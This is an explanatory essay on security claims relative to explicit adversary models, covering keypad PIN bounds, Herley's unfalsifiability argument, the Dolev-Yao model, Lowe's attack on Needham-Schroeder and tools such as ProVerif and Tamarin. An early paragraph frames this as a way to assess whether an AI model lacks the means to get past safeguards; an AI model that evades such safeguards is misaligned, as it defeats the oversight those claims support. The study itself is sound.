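# Security guarantees relative to an explicit adversary model, and what they would mean for AI systems

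## What a security claim says, and why "no attack found" is too weak

A security guarantee is a claim that no attacker with stated powers can defeat a system, except with a stated small probability. Cryptographers developed this kind of claim from the 1980s onward, and it underlies the encryption in bank payments, web browsing and private messaging. Earlier designers had mostly trusted a cipher because capable people had tried to break it and failed. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, says that the emergence of definitions changed the field more than any new algorithm, proof or technology. A definition here is an exact statement of what counts as breaking a system and what the attacker can do.

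People who assess AI systems have begun to borrow this form of claim. A developer who cannot show that a model has good intentions might still show that it lacks the means to get past a particular set of safeguards, which would also be a claim relative to an adversary's stated powers. How far we could rely on it depends on how such claims work in the field that invented them.

### The four parts of a claim

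Written out in full, a claim has four parts: a system S, a goal G that counts as success for the opponent, a class of adversaries, and a bound ε (the Greek letter epsilon, by custom a small number). They fit together in one sentence:

> For every adversary A in the class, the probability that A reaches goal G against system S is at most ε.

The adversary is the opponent in a security claim. Its powers define it, so a teenager and an intelligence agency with the same powers are the same adversary. Bellare and Rogaway, in their introductory notes on cryptography, let the adversary stand for the source of all possible threats. An adversary model explicitly states the opponent's access (what it can touch), its knowledge, its skill or computing power (what it can work out or do), and its goal. The adversary class is the set of all opponents that fit the model. The guarantee covers every member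 of the class, so a designer who can prove it doesn't need to guess which attack will come.

Most examples in the field concern messages between a sender and a receiver, usually called Alice and Bob. Encryption turns a message into ciphertext, which should be useless to anyone without the key, a string that the legitimate parties keep secret. A protocol is a set of rules for who sends which message to whom, and in what order. A nonce is a number that a party uses only once, typically chosen at random. If Bob's reply has to contain Alice's nonce, nobody can pass off a recording of an old reply as a new one.

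A passive adversary only listens, while an active one also changes, withholds or forges messages. Confidentiality fails if the adversary reads Alice's message (Bernstein, 2026, *Symmetric cryptanalysis*), and integrity fails if Bob accepts a forged message as hers. Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume the adversary knows everything about the system except the key.

### A keypad and its worn keys

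Suppose a door has a keypad that locks after three wrong tries, and the owner has drawn its four-digit PIN at random from the 10,000 possibilities. The adversary can reach the keys and knows how the device works, but knows nothing about the PIN. Whatever its strategy, it can try at most three of the 10,000 equally likely PINs, so its chance of opening the door is at most 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. This bound doesn't depend on how the adversary picks its guesses, so it holds for every adversary that fits this description, including those with unlimited computing power.

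Now suppose that four of the keys show wear. An adversary who looks at them knows the code's four digits and lacks only their order. Four different digits have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so three tries succeed with probability 3 in 24, or 12.5%. The same lock now has a much weaker guarantee, because this probability is more than 400 times the earlier figure.

A random PIN may also repeat a digit, in which case fewer keys wear down. Counting the PINs that fit each pattern gives the whole picture:

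| Worn keys | PINs that fit | Chance in three tries | Share of all random PINs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 12.5% | 50.4% |
| 3 | 36 | 8.3% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 14 | 21.4% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |

Weighting each chance by its share gives 11.35%. A manufacturer who expects keys to wear could therefore still make an honest claim about the class of adversaries who inspect the keypad, with ε set to 11.35%.

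Other changes to the claim matter just as much. An adversary with a camera above the door has a 100% chance of getting in. If the goal is instead to shut the owner out, any passer-by who knows nothing about the PIN can almost certainly succeed by typing three wrong numbers. Whether the keypad "is secure" therefore has no answer until somebody specifies all four parts of the claim. The 3-in-10,000 claim remains true despite the worn keys, because it only ever covered people who know nothing about the PIN.

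Designers do leave parts of a security claim unstated. Some have proposed drawing cryptographic keys from biological sources, on the theory that biology is too complex to predict. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits twelve such schemes and finds that their attacker models are mostly implicit. Of 24 security claims, 14 had no support, 10 had partial support and none had full support. Several designers cited passing statistical tests of randomness as evidence of strength. Such tests can show that an output looks random, but not whether an attacker could produce the same output, because they don't model an attacker.

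### Three statements that sound alike

People use the word "secure" for at least three different findings, and the differences are large.

"No attack was found" describes the past efforts of particular people, so its value as evidence depends on who looked, for how long, and what they stood to gain. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, points out that a system nobody has reason to attack may appear secure only until somebody has one. Böhme opens with the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest, where a single entrant, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. The flaws existed before the contest, even though Chrome alone had some 3.5 billion users and an elite team at Google had been hunting for flaws of this kind.

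"No attack exists within this model" is a theorem, and in the example of the keypad and its blind guesser, counting proves it completely. Such theorems are rare in cryptography because an adversary with unlimited time can break most practical ciphers by trying every possible key.

So cryptographers mostly prove that any attack within the model would solve a problem believed to be hard. One such problem is factoring a very large number. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. The proof is a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the system into a solution of the problem. If the problem really is hard, there is no such attack. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, finds the usual name "provable security" misleading for this reason and sometimes prefers "reductionist security". Bellare considers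 the central step to be writing down the model and the definition, which involves no proof.

One of Bellare's examples shows the four parts at work in a real product. The CBC MAC is a method for computing a short tag from a message and a secret key, so that the receiver can check that nobody has altered the message. It uses a block cipher, which scrambles text in blocks of a fixed length. Consider an adversary who computes for time t and sees q messages with correct tags, each n blocks long. Its chance of forging a tag for a new message is at most

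> δ + (3q²n² + 1) / 2^l

where l is the block length in bits, and δ is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function with about the same effort. The system is the CBC MAC and the goal is a forged tag. The limits on t and q mark out the class, and the formula is the bound.

With 64-bit blocks, as in DES, the standard cipher of the time, and messages of 16 blocks, the fraction is about 1 in 22,000 for an adversary who has seen about a million tagged messages (2^20). After 268 million messages (2^28) it reaches 3, and since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee no longer rules anything out. A bank that uses the method can work out from this when to change its key. Nobody has proved that δ is small; people believe it is because the cipher has withstood a great deal of study. The guarantee therefore still relies on "no attack was found", but only for the cipher, and the theorem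 extends confidence in the cipher to the rest of the method.

Known attacks limit how much security a proof can establish. Preneel and van Oorschot found an attack that breaks the CBC MAC after about 2^(l/2) messages, where l is the block length in bits. For 64-bit blocks, that is some 4.3 billion messages. The proof rules out success, roughly, for anyone who has seen fewer. Bellare calls attacks and proofs opposite sides of the same coin, since the designer knows how strong the method is when both give the same limit.

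### Failure by chance and failure by choice

In much of engineering, a long record without failure is decent evidence of reliability. If a part fails at random and has survived 10,000 independent uses, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the next use will resemble the earlier ones, but an attacker can deliberately make it different.

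Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* calls the two situations programming Murphy's computer, where the programmer contends with bad luck, and programming Satan's computer, where an adversary controls the network and its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Suppose a program gives a wrong result on one input out of 2^64. Random use will very probably never trigger the fault, but an adversary who knows the input will send it immediately. The claim includes the words "for every adversary" because security depends on the worst case rather than the average over all inputs.

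A login protocol by Woo and Lam shows the same shift. Alice wants to log on to Bob's machine, but she shares a key only with a security server, Sam. Bob's machine sends her a nonce, she returns it encrypted, Bob's machine passes the result to Sam, and Sam sends back the decrypted nonce for comparison. Sam's answer doesn't include the name of the person logging in, so Bob's machine matches it to a request only because it arrives shortly afterwards. This would nearly always work on a network that only drops or delays occasional messages. But an active adversary, Charlie, can start a login in Alice's name at about the same time as she starts her own, swap Sam's two answers, and get in.

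The paper's most instructive case is a bank fraud, because the thieves never guessed a PIN. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing on the card tied the PIN to the account. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN, and took money from the other person's account. He taught the trick to others, and the fraud led to at least two criminal trials. Nobody broke the encryption, and PINs were as hard to guess as before. The protection was designed to stop thieves from finding out a customer's PIN, which they didn't need to do to take the money.

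Such a flaw can go unnoticed for more than a decade, even though these protocols are only two to five messages long. Denning and Sacco published one in 1982 in which Alice signs a session key, encrypts the result for Bob and sends it. Twelve years later, Abadi noticed that Bob can remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed key afresh for Charlie, and impersonate Alice until her timestamp expires. A flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol took seventeen years to find. Throughout those years, "no attack found" was an accurate report on both protocols, although specialists had every opportunity to study them.

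Anderson and Needham recommend what they call the explicitness principle. A protocol's messages should name the parties they refer to and state the type and freshness of each item, and its designers should state their starting assumptions and goals. They offer these rules as useful but expressly do not claim that they are necessary or sufficient, and there is a general reason for caution about calling them necessary.

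### Herley's asymmetry

Twelve or seventeen quiet years could simply mean that people should wait longer before trusting a system. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no wait is long enough, and that the damage spreads to claims which look quite different. The argument goes in steps:

1. To call a system secure is to predict that certain bad outcomes will not happen to it, with no end date.
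2. Without an end date, events can confirm the prediction "this will go wrong" but can never refute it. Any length of trouble-free use is compatible with a break-in tomorrow.
3. Observers can therefore learn that a system is insecure, by watching it fail. They can never learn by observation that it is secure.
4. "Measure X is necessary for security" means that every secure system has X. To refute it, somebody must produce a secure system that lacks X.
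5. Nobody can identify any system as secure. So no observation can refute the claim that X is necessary.

By contrast, one successful attack on a system that has a measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient. Herley concludes that security advice corrects itself in only one direction. A new attack, or just the idea of one, can justify adding a precaution, but no possible observation can justify removing one, so the list of precautions keeps growing.

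Passwords are the main example. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that such a password is insecure, because the sixteenth year may be different. A separate password for every account protects each account from a breach at another. But someone who treats this as necessary, and has 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, must memorise 4,525 random bits: 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for matching them to accounts. Herley compares this to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. In an interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), Herley says that mistakes in password advice were to be expected, but that spending decades cut off from any evidence of them was avoidable.

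Claiming only that a measure improves security doesn't solve the problem, Herley thinks, unless someone says what would count against the claim. If users with the measure fare no better than users without it, a defender can always explain why. The measure may help only in an event that hasn't happened yet, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier way in for now. The attack may be so rare that only a study of millions of users would detect the difference. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they mean that no such result could refute the claim.

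The argument depends heavily on the missing end date. A bank could test the claim "people who never change their password will lose more money this year than people who do" and find it false, and Herley accepts claims about measured outcomes under stated conditions. But the unqualified claim "you must do this to be secure" cannot be shown to be false, and most security advice takes that form.

Every adversary model makes assumptions about what the adversary can and cannot do, but experience exposes only the mistakes that underestimate the adversary. If designers wrongly assume that nobody can carry out some computation, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. If they wrongly assume that an adversary could steal the file of stored passwords, they will spend money defending against a theft that could never happen, and nothing will show them that the money was wasted.

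### What a proof is about

Cryptographers reply to this asymmetry that observation is the wrong tool for showing that a system is secure, and many of them regard that reply as the point of their subject. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* quotes Hugo Krawczyk, a designer of widely used protocols, who argues that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks on a scheme are infeasible, so the only way to show it is to build a formal model and reason inside it. The same survey quotes Victor Shoup, who goes further and holds that a proof excludes all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined".

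This answer succeeds for claims of sufficiency, as Herley had already granted. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a 1976 method for two parties to agree on a secret key over an open line, has a proof of security that assumes an underlying mathematical problem is hard. Nobody claims that it is the only way to share a key, so the asymmetry does not apply to it. Within a stated model, even claims of necessity can be shown to be false. For example, a keypad code does not need six digits to hold a blind guesser's chance of success below 1 in 1,000, since four digits and three tries already give 3 in 10,000.

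Herley and van Oorschot reply that all this concerns the model. Deduction establishes with certainty what follows from the premises, but only observation can show whether a particular machine satisfies them. They borrow an example from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who noted that Euclid's theorems hold for anything that fits his definitions, but geometry cannot settle whether physical space fits them. A conclusion is therefore less than rigorous if it combines a rigorous proof with a less than rigorous judgement about the world. They apply the point to a claim most people would accept without thought, that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. The claim is empty if "more secure" means "longer". If it means "less likely to end in a break-in", its truth depends on whether there are attackers for whom length is an obstacle, and length does not hinder an attacker who steals the key.

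The rejoinder seems right, and the history of ciphers has examples. In the late 1990s, the US standards institute NIST held a competition for a new encryption standard. The designers of one candidate, DFC, offered a proof that a component of the cipher protected it against certain kinds of attack under a certain mathematical model. Other cryptographers then attacked reduced versions of DFC using methods outside the model, according to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*. The designers conceded that such a cipher had to be sound on ordinary grounds even without the component, but maintained that the proof still added something. Nobody had refuted the theorem, and both positions are consistent with it.

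In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object to the philosophy behind the rejoinder. Herley and van Oorschot follow Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must run some risk of refutation. Spring and colleagues reply that philosophers of science gave up this view long ago, and that working scientists reason from mechanisms and models far more than from single refutable sentences. This counts against the complaint that security research is unscientific. It counts less against the asymmetry, which is a logical point about undated predictions, and Herley takes no side on where science begins. Still, understanding a mechanism can sometimes show that a security measure is unnecessary against a particular adversary, which Herley thought nothing could show. For example, a keylogger is a program that records what a person types, so we know without any statistics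 that a twenty-character password is no better against it than a short one.

Herley and van Oorschot treat the gap between model and world as permanent. Böhme agrees that a proof covers only specific properties, in a specific model, under specific assumptions, and expects exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large piece of software. But Böhme also proposes treating each successful attack on a proven system as a counterexample, as mathematicians do with a case that breaks a conjecture. The next steps are to find the assumption that failed, repair both the system and the method used to verify it, and look for another counterexample. This process brings the model closer to the real system, but it can't certify that the two match, and it depends on somebody finding the counterexamples before a criminal does.

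In the meantime, the proof shortens the list of things to worry about. In Herley and van Oorschot's phrase, it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, found by feeding them random programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which came with a mathematical proof of correctness. According to *The HACMS program*, its bugs were in an unverified front end and in the description of the hardware, both of which the proof had assumed to be correct. In the middle stages, which the proof covered, Regehr's team searched for about six years of processor time and found none of the bugs that turned up in every other compiler.

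When press reports suggested that the US National Security Agency was reading traffic protected by Diffie–Hellman, outside researchers again had only a few places to look. The method rests on a handful of well-understood assumptions, so they could go through each one and work out where the weakness in the deployed systems probably was.

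## The Dolev-Yao adversary, who controls the network but cannot break the cipher

We can check a protocol's assumptions one by one only if somebody has written them down. For protocols that run over an open network, the list most people use today began with Needham and Schroeder's *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978), which presents ways for two computers to confirm each other's identity. They assumed an intruder who can put a computer on every communication path, and so can copy, alter, replay or invent messages. They admitted that this might look extreme, but thought it the only safe view for a designer to take. They also assumed that the intruder could not readily find keys by trying them all or by analysing the cipher.

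They also make two assumptions that are easy to miss: every legitimate party has a secure machine to compute on, and the protocols are for parties "that choose to communicate securely". The intruder of 1978 therefore controls the network, but nothing suggests that he also has an account on it, and this turned out to matter a great deal seventeen years later.

### The assumptions of 1983

Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, turned the intruder into a mathematical object. They did so because attacks on protocols can be complicated, and informal arguments that a protocol is safe often contain mistakes. Their setting is public-key encryption, in which each user X has an encryption function E_X that anyone can apply and a decryption function D_X that undoes it. They assumed the following:

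- **The encryption.** Nobody can break the encryption functions. Everyone can look up every E_X in a public directory, nobody can tamper with the directory, and only X knows D_X.
- **The protocol.** Only the two users who wish to communicate take part, with no help from a third party. Every pair of users follows the same format.
- **The adversary.** He can obtain any message that passes through the network. He is a legitimate user, so he can start a conversation with anyone. He will also get the opportunity to be the receiver in a conversation that any other user starts.

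The model limits the kinds of operation the adversary can perform, but not his computing time. For example, he cannot undo E_X without D_X. The model also contains no probabilities. Either some sequence of permitted operations gives him the message or none does, so the bound ε in the security claim is zero.

### Reading a message without breaking the encryption

In Dolev and Yao's first example, Alice sends Bob a secret text M, and Bob returns it to show that it arrived. Each message also includes the unencrypted names of its sender and receiver.

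> 1. Alice → Bob: E_B(M)
> 2. Bob → Alice: E_A(M)

Charlie, the adversary, can read M even though it never travels unencrypted and only Alice and Bob can decrypt these two messages. He intercepts Alice's message and sends the same E_B(M) to Bob under his own name. The protocol requires Bob to decrypt whatever arrives and return it encrypted for the sender, so he replies with E_C(M), which Charlie decrypts with his own key.

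Dolev and Yao proved a theorem that catches this flaw and every other flaw of its kind. It concerns what they call cascade protocols, in which the users build each message purely by adding and removing layers of encryption. Such a protocol is secure if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Every message between X and Y contains some layer of E_X or E_Y.
2. No user, in producing a reply, applies his own decryption function without also applying his own encryption function.

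(Here each string of operations is in its shortest form, after neighbouring pairs such as E_B D_B have cancelled.) The example meets the first condition, since M is always under E_B or E_A. It fails the second, because Bob's reply to Alice is the operation E_A D_B, which contains D_B but not E_B. When Charlie writes to him, the operation becomes E_C D_B, and the attack fits on one line:

> D_C (E_C D_B) E_B M = M

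Bob contributes the bracketed part. Everything to the left of M cancels, so the protocol is broken. In this model, the adversary wins if he can combine his own operations with those he can get honest users to perform so that nothing is left around M. The second condition prevents this. If every reply that removes a layer of Bob's encryption also contains a layer of it, the same is true of every combination of replies, so Charlie can never remove Bob's encryption without putting some back.

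A corollary is that in a secure cascade protocol, if Bob can read M, Alice cannot recover M by decrypting Bob's reply, so such a protocol cannot give her the confirmation that the example was meant to provide. The corollary also rules out an authentication method that Diffie and Hellman suggested, in which Alice sends E_B(D_A(M)) and Bob answers with E_A(D_B(M)).

Putting the sender's name inside the encryption prevents this attack. Alice sends E_B(M, Alice) and Bob replies with E_A(M, Bob). If Charlie forwards Alice's message as his own, Bob sees that the name inside is Alice's, not Charlie's, and does not reply. Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure against their adversary.

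They then ask what happens if a cautious designer encrypts M once more before adding the name:

> 1. Alice → Bob: E_B(E_B(M), Alice)
> 2. Bob → Alice: E_A(E_A(M), Bob)

Surprisingly, as they put it, this protocol is breakable. Charlie records Bob's reply. Write P for the part inside the outer layer, so that P stands for E_A(M) together with Bob's name, and Charlie holds E_A(P). The attack takes two conversations with Alice:

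1. Charlie adds his own name to E_A(P), encrypts the result for Alice, and sends her E_A(E_A(P), Charlie). This has exactly the form of an opening message from Charlie.
2. Alice removes both layers and replies with E_C(E_C(P), Alice). Charlie decrypts it and has P, which contains E_A(M).
3. He opens a second conversation with E_A(E_A(M), Charlie).
4. Alice replies with E_C(E_C(M), Alice), and Charlie reads M.

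The extra inner layer is harmful because it has no name attached. Because E_A is public, anyone can wrap that layer in an outer one containing his own name, and Alice will then remove the inner layer for him without checking whose it was. In the simpler protocol, she checks a name every time she decrypts.

Few people would have guessed this, so it is useful to have a procedure that does not rely on guessing. Dolev and Yao gave an algorithm that decides whether any two-party protocol that uses encryption and names in this way is secure. The number of steps grows at most as the eighth power of the length of the protocol's description. The algorithm only covers protocols in which each message results from applying such operations to the message before it. It therefore cannot analyze protocols in which a party generates a nonce, remembers it and later checks that it has come back, such as the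 one Needham and Schroeder had published five years earlier.

### Deduction rules

Later researchers kept the adversary and replaced the strings of operations with rules of deduction, which handle nonces, shared keys and messages with many parts. The standard set, as Cortier and Kremer, in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, give it, is short:

| If the adversary has | he can derive |
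|---|---|
| x and y | the pair (x, y) |
| the pair (x, y) | x, and also y |
| x and a shared key k | x encrypted under k |
| x encrypted under k, and k | x |
| x and Bob's public key | x encrypted for Bob |
| x encrypted for Bob, and Bob's private key | x |

The adversary starts with all public information, his own keys, and every message he has seen. He may apply the rules as often as he likes and send anything he can derive to anyone. A value is secret if no sequence of these steps lets him derive it. The assumption that nobody can break the encryption is built into the table, which has no rule for getting from an encrypted message to its contents without the key.

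Suppose the adversary has seen the pair (k₁, k₂), the pair (k₃, a), and a nonce n encrypted under a key that consists of k₁ and k₃ together. He splits the first pair to get k₁ and the second to get k₃, joins them, and decrypts n. A computer can quickly decide whether the adversary can derive a given message, because it only has to check pieces of that message and of the messages he has already seen. In each round it adds the pieces he can derive in one step from what he has, and it stops when a round adds nothing new.

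Some goals require more than preventing the adversary from deriving a message. In an election where people vote 0 or 1, the adversary already knows both values, so keeping Alice's vote secret means that he can't tell a run in which she votes 0 from one in which she votes 1. For such cases Cortier and Kremer define a second notion, under which two sequences of messages are equivalent if every test available to the adversary gives the same result on both.

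### Lowe's attack

The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol has seven messages, four of which only fetch public keys from a server. If Alice and Bob already have each other's keys, three messages remain. Alice generates the nonce Na, and Bob generates the nonce Nb.

> 1. Alice → Bob: (Na, Alice), encrypted for Bob
> 2. Bob → Alice: (Na, Nb), encrypted for Alice
> 3. Alice → Bob: (Nb), encrypted for Bob

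The reasoning behind the protocol seems sound. Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that Bob is there. Bob concludes the same about Alice when Nb comes back, because only she can decrypt the second message.

In 1995 the Oxford computer scientist Gavin Lowe showed that Bob's conclusion does not follow. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, supposes that Alice opens an ordinary session with Charlie, who is a user of the network like any other, but dishonest. Charlie then runs a second session at the same time, with Bob:

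1. **Alice → Charlie:** (Na, Alice), encrypted for Charlie. Charlie decrypts it and learns Na.
2. **Charlie, posing as Alice → Bob:** (Na, Alice), encrypted for Bob. It looks to Bob as though Alice wants to talk.
3. **Bob → Alice, but Charlie intercepts it:** (Na, Nb), encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read this.
4. **Charlie → Alice:** the same encrypted message, unchanged. Alice is waiting for Charlie to return Na with a new nonce, and this is what she finds.
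5. **Alice → Charlie:** (Nb), encrypted for Charlie. She has now decrypted Bob's nonce and handed it over.
6. **Charlie, posing as Alice → Bob:** (Nb), encrypted for Bob.

Bob has received every message the protocol requires and believes he has set up a session with Alice, who has not tried to contact him. Charlie used only moves in the table. He decrypted with his own key, encrypted with Bob's public key, and forwarded one message he couldn't read.

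The damage can go beyond a mistaken belief. Earlier authors had suggested that Alice and Bob could include the two nonces in later messages to prove who was writing, since nobody else knew them, but Charlie now knows both. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can send the nonces with an instruction to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

The repair adds Bob's name to the second message, which becomes (Bob, Na, Nb), encrypted for Alice. When Charlie forwards this in step 4, Alice finds Bob's name where she expected Charlie's and stops. Charlie can't change the name because he can't decrypt the message. The repair is an instance of Anderson and Needham's explicitness principle, and Lowe cites an earlier statement of the same advice that Needham also co-wrote. In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe.

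### From one small system to all of them

The proof came the following year, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. Lowe modelled a very small system in FDR, a model checker, which explores every sequence of events that a system can produce and compares them with a specification. The system had one initiator, Alice, and one responder, Bob, each with a single nonce and so able to take part in only one run. It also had an intruder who could do anything the deduction rules allow. The specification required that Bob commit to a session with Alice only if she had started a run with him.

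On the original protocol, FDR found a sequence of eight events after which Bob could commit to a session with Alice, although Alice had only tried to reach the intruder. The opposite check passed, so the protocol did correctly authenticate Bob to Alice. On the repaired protocol, FDR found no attack in either direction. Such checks typically took less than two minutes.

Finding no attack when each person runs the protocol once proves little by itself, because a real network has many users running many sessions, and Charlie might collect something useful from each. Lowe addressed this by hand, assuming an attack on a network of any size and working out how many honest runs Charlie would need for it.

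Suppose Charlie poses as Bob to Alice. He has to return Na, which Alice sent encrypted for Bob. Since he can't decrypt that message, he must get Bob to do it, which he can do only by replaying it as the first message of a run with Bob. The attack therefore needs only one run by Alice and one by Bob. The small system contains both, so FDR would have found the attack.

To deceive Bob by posing as Alice, Charlie has to return Nb, which Bob sent encrypted for Alice in a message that contains Bob's name. Only Alice can decrypt that message, and she will accept it only if she is running the protocol with Bob. In that case, Bob is right to think that Alice wants to talk to him.

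The remaining case is several intruders working together, with many identities, keys and nonces. Lowe replaces these with a single identity, key and nonce. Honest users behave the same way whatever nonce someone else chooses, so the attack still works after the renaming and becomes an attack by one intruder on the small system. Two minutes of computing and a few pages of argument therefore cover an infinite class of adversaries.

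Lowe states that his proof assumes the intruder cannot guess keys, private keys stay private, and nobody can alter an encrypted message before replaying it. The last assumption can fail in systems that encrypt long messages with cipher block chaining, where an adversary may be able to split the encryption of (x, y) into an encryption of x and an encryption of y. This ability would add a rule to the table, and he says his proof is not valid in that case.

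### Whether Charlie is allowed

Needham did not accept that anyone had broken his protocol. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who knew him, recalls that he was "jolly annoyed", as were other senior security researchers. As Paulson explains their objection in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, the attack requires Alice to open a session with a criminal. The protocols in the 1978 paper were meant for parties who choose to communicate securely, and the paper's intruder controlled the network but did not have the identity of a user. Lowe's attack is impossible for that intruder, and the protocol does what its designers said it would.

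Needham had a second reason to care, because he had helped develop a method for analysing such protocols and had applied it to this one. The method, published in *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989), works out what each party is entitled to believe. A typical rule is that if Alice believes only she and Bob know a key, and she receives a message encrypted under it, she may conclude that Bob once sent that message. The analyst translates each message into a statement, writes down what everyone believes at the start, and applies the rules to see what they believe at the end.

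The logic was good at exposing hidden assumptions. It showed that Needham and Schroeder's other protocol, for shared keys, works only if Bob assumes that the key he receives is new, an assumption they hadn't noticed they were making. The public-key protocol needed a similar assumption about the public keys that the server delivers. The analysis found no other problem with it, and concluded, among other things, that Bob may believe that Alice regards Na as a secret between herself and Bob.

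In Lowe's attack this belief is false, because Alice regards Na as a secret between herself and Charlie. The error comes from how Burrows and colleagues translate the protocol's last message. That message contains only Nb, but they translate it as a statement by Alice about the secrets she shares with Bob, reasoning that she wouldn't have sent it unless she believed this. That is true if she is talking to Bob, but in the attack she is talking to Charlie. They also assume at the start that Bob believes Nb is a secret between him and Alice, but an insider can get Alice to reveal it.

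Lowe calls the 1989 proof incorrect. "A Logic of Authentication", which contains the proof, offers a defence in its introduction, where it allows for hostile intruders but says it makes no attempt to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal". It cites Dolev and Yao's paper as an example of work on matters it leaves out, such as the unauthorised release of secrets. Dolev and Yao had made the adversary a legitimate user six years earlier. They had also examined a weaker adversary, the "impatient saboteur", who starts conversations but never waits for anyone to contact him. He could not carry out Lowe's attack, because it begins with Alice contacting Charlie.

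The protocol is therefore secure against one class of adversaries and insecure against a larger one, and everyone in the dispute had the mathematics of the attack right. Halpern and Pucella use the case in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* to argue that an analysis should state whether the adversary is an insider, since most methods include this assumption only implicitly and readers may overlook it.

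Lowe's class is the better choice for a designer in practice, because the victim of the attack is Bob, who has had no dealings with Charlie. To rely on the 1978 guarantee, Bob needs to know that everyone with whom Alice ever opens a session is honest, and he has no way to find out. Cortier and Kremer think it debatable whether Lowe's finding was an attack under the original assumptions, but consider those assumptions untenable now that computers run malware and people connect to fraudulent websites. They give an example of the same pattern in Google's single sign-on, which lets people log in once and then use many services. In 2008, while building a formal model of it, Alessandro Armando and colleagues discovered that a dishonest service could impersonate any of its users at another service. The flaw has since been corrected.

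### What automated provers establish

After Lowe's discovery, according to *Formalization of security* (2026), researchers used the Dolev-Yao model extensively to verify protocols. They also wanted tools that wouldn't need a handmade argument to extend results from small systems to large ones. The limits of such a tool depend on how many sessions it has to consider.

If the number of sessions is fixed, a program can always determine whether a secret leaks, even though the adversary can choose from infinitely many messages. Finding an attack is NP-complete, which means roughly that an attack is easy to check once found but can be very hard to find. Cortier and Kremer report that in practice such tools can analyze two or three sessions in reasonable time. If the tools find no attack, one that needs an additional session may still exist.

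With no limit on sessions, secrecy is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly tell for every protocol whether its secret is safe. The proof builds a protocol around the Post correspondence problem, which is already known to be undecidable. An instance of that problem is a list of pairs of strings, (u₁, v₁), (u₂, v₂) and so on. It has a solution if some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same string when we join the u's as when we join the v's. In the protocol, an honest party accepts an encrypted pair of strings and adds some uᵢ to the first string and the matching vᵢ to the second before returning them. It also returns a secret, encrypted with a key that the adversary can obtain only if the two strings in his pair are identical. He can request as many extensions as he likes, so he can learn the secret exactly when the instance has a solution. A program that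 could always tell whether the secret is safe could therefore also decide whether any instance has a solution, which no program can do.

This means that every general tool has to give something up, though it does not contradict Dolev and Yao's algorithm, which applies to a much narrower family of protocols. ProVerif and Tamarin, among the most widely adopted tools according to *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026), give up different things.

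ProVerif works automatically. It first simplifies the protocol by turning each step into a rule of the form "if the adversary has this, he can get that", which he may use any number of times and in any order. The simplified adversary can do everything the real one can and sometimes more, so when ProVerif proves that a secret is safe, it is safe in the original model too. However, ProVerif sometimes reports attacks that are impossible in the original model. For example, a participant might be willing to decrypt either of two ciphertexts, but not both, and give the secret to anyone who can show the contents of both. The secret is safe, but ProVerif reports an attack because the simplified adversary can have both ciphertexts decrypted.

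Tamarin models the protocol more closely and searches backwards from a violation of the property for a sequence of events that could lead to it. If the search ends, it produces either a proof or a concrete attack. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes the search as unbounded in the number of sessions, messages and participants. It may never end, in which case the user can guide it by hand or supply intermediate results. ProVerif may also fail to finish, though Cortier and Kremer say that this is rare on practical examples. Their textbook includes an exercise in which students rediscover Lowe's attack with ProVerif.

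A successful proof shows that the stated property holds in every run of the model, however the honest parties' steps interleave and whatever the adversary derives and sends. Such proofs exist for protocols that many of us use daily. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) lists applications of Tamarin to 5G mobile networks, the EMV standard for payment cards, and the Noise family of protocols for setting up encrypted connections. In *A Formal Analysis of the iMessage PQ3 Messaging Protocol*, Basin, Linker and Sasse give machine-checked Tamarin proofs for the protocol behind Apple's messaging service, against adversaries who may have a quantum computer. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) used Tamarin on protocols that let AI agents make payments.

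Verification has also moved to an earlier stage of design. When the messaging service Signal adopted PQXDH, a new way of agreeing on keys, the verification firm Cryspen helped to model it in ProVerif and improve it. For the next component, SPQR, the firm took part from the beginning of the design, according to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. Connell and Schmidt (2025) announced SPQR in October 2025, in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets*, as a protection against future quantum computers.

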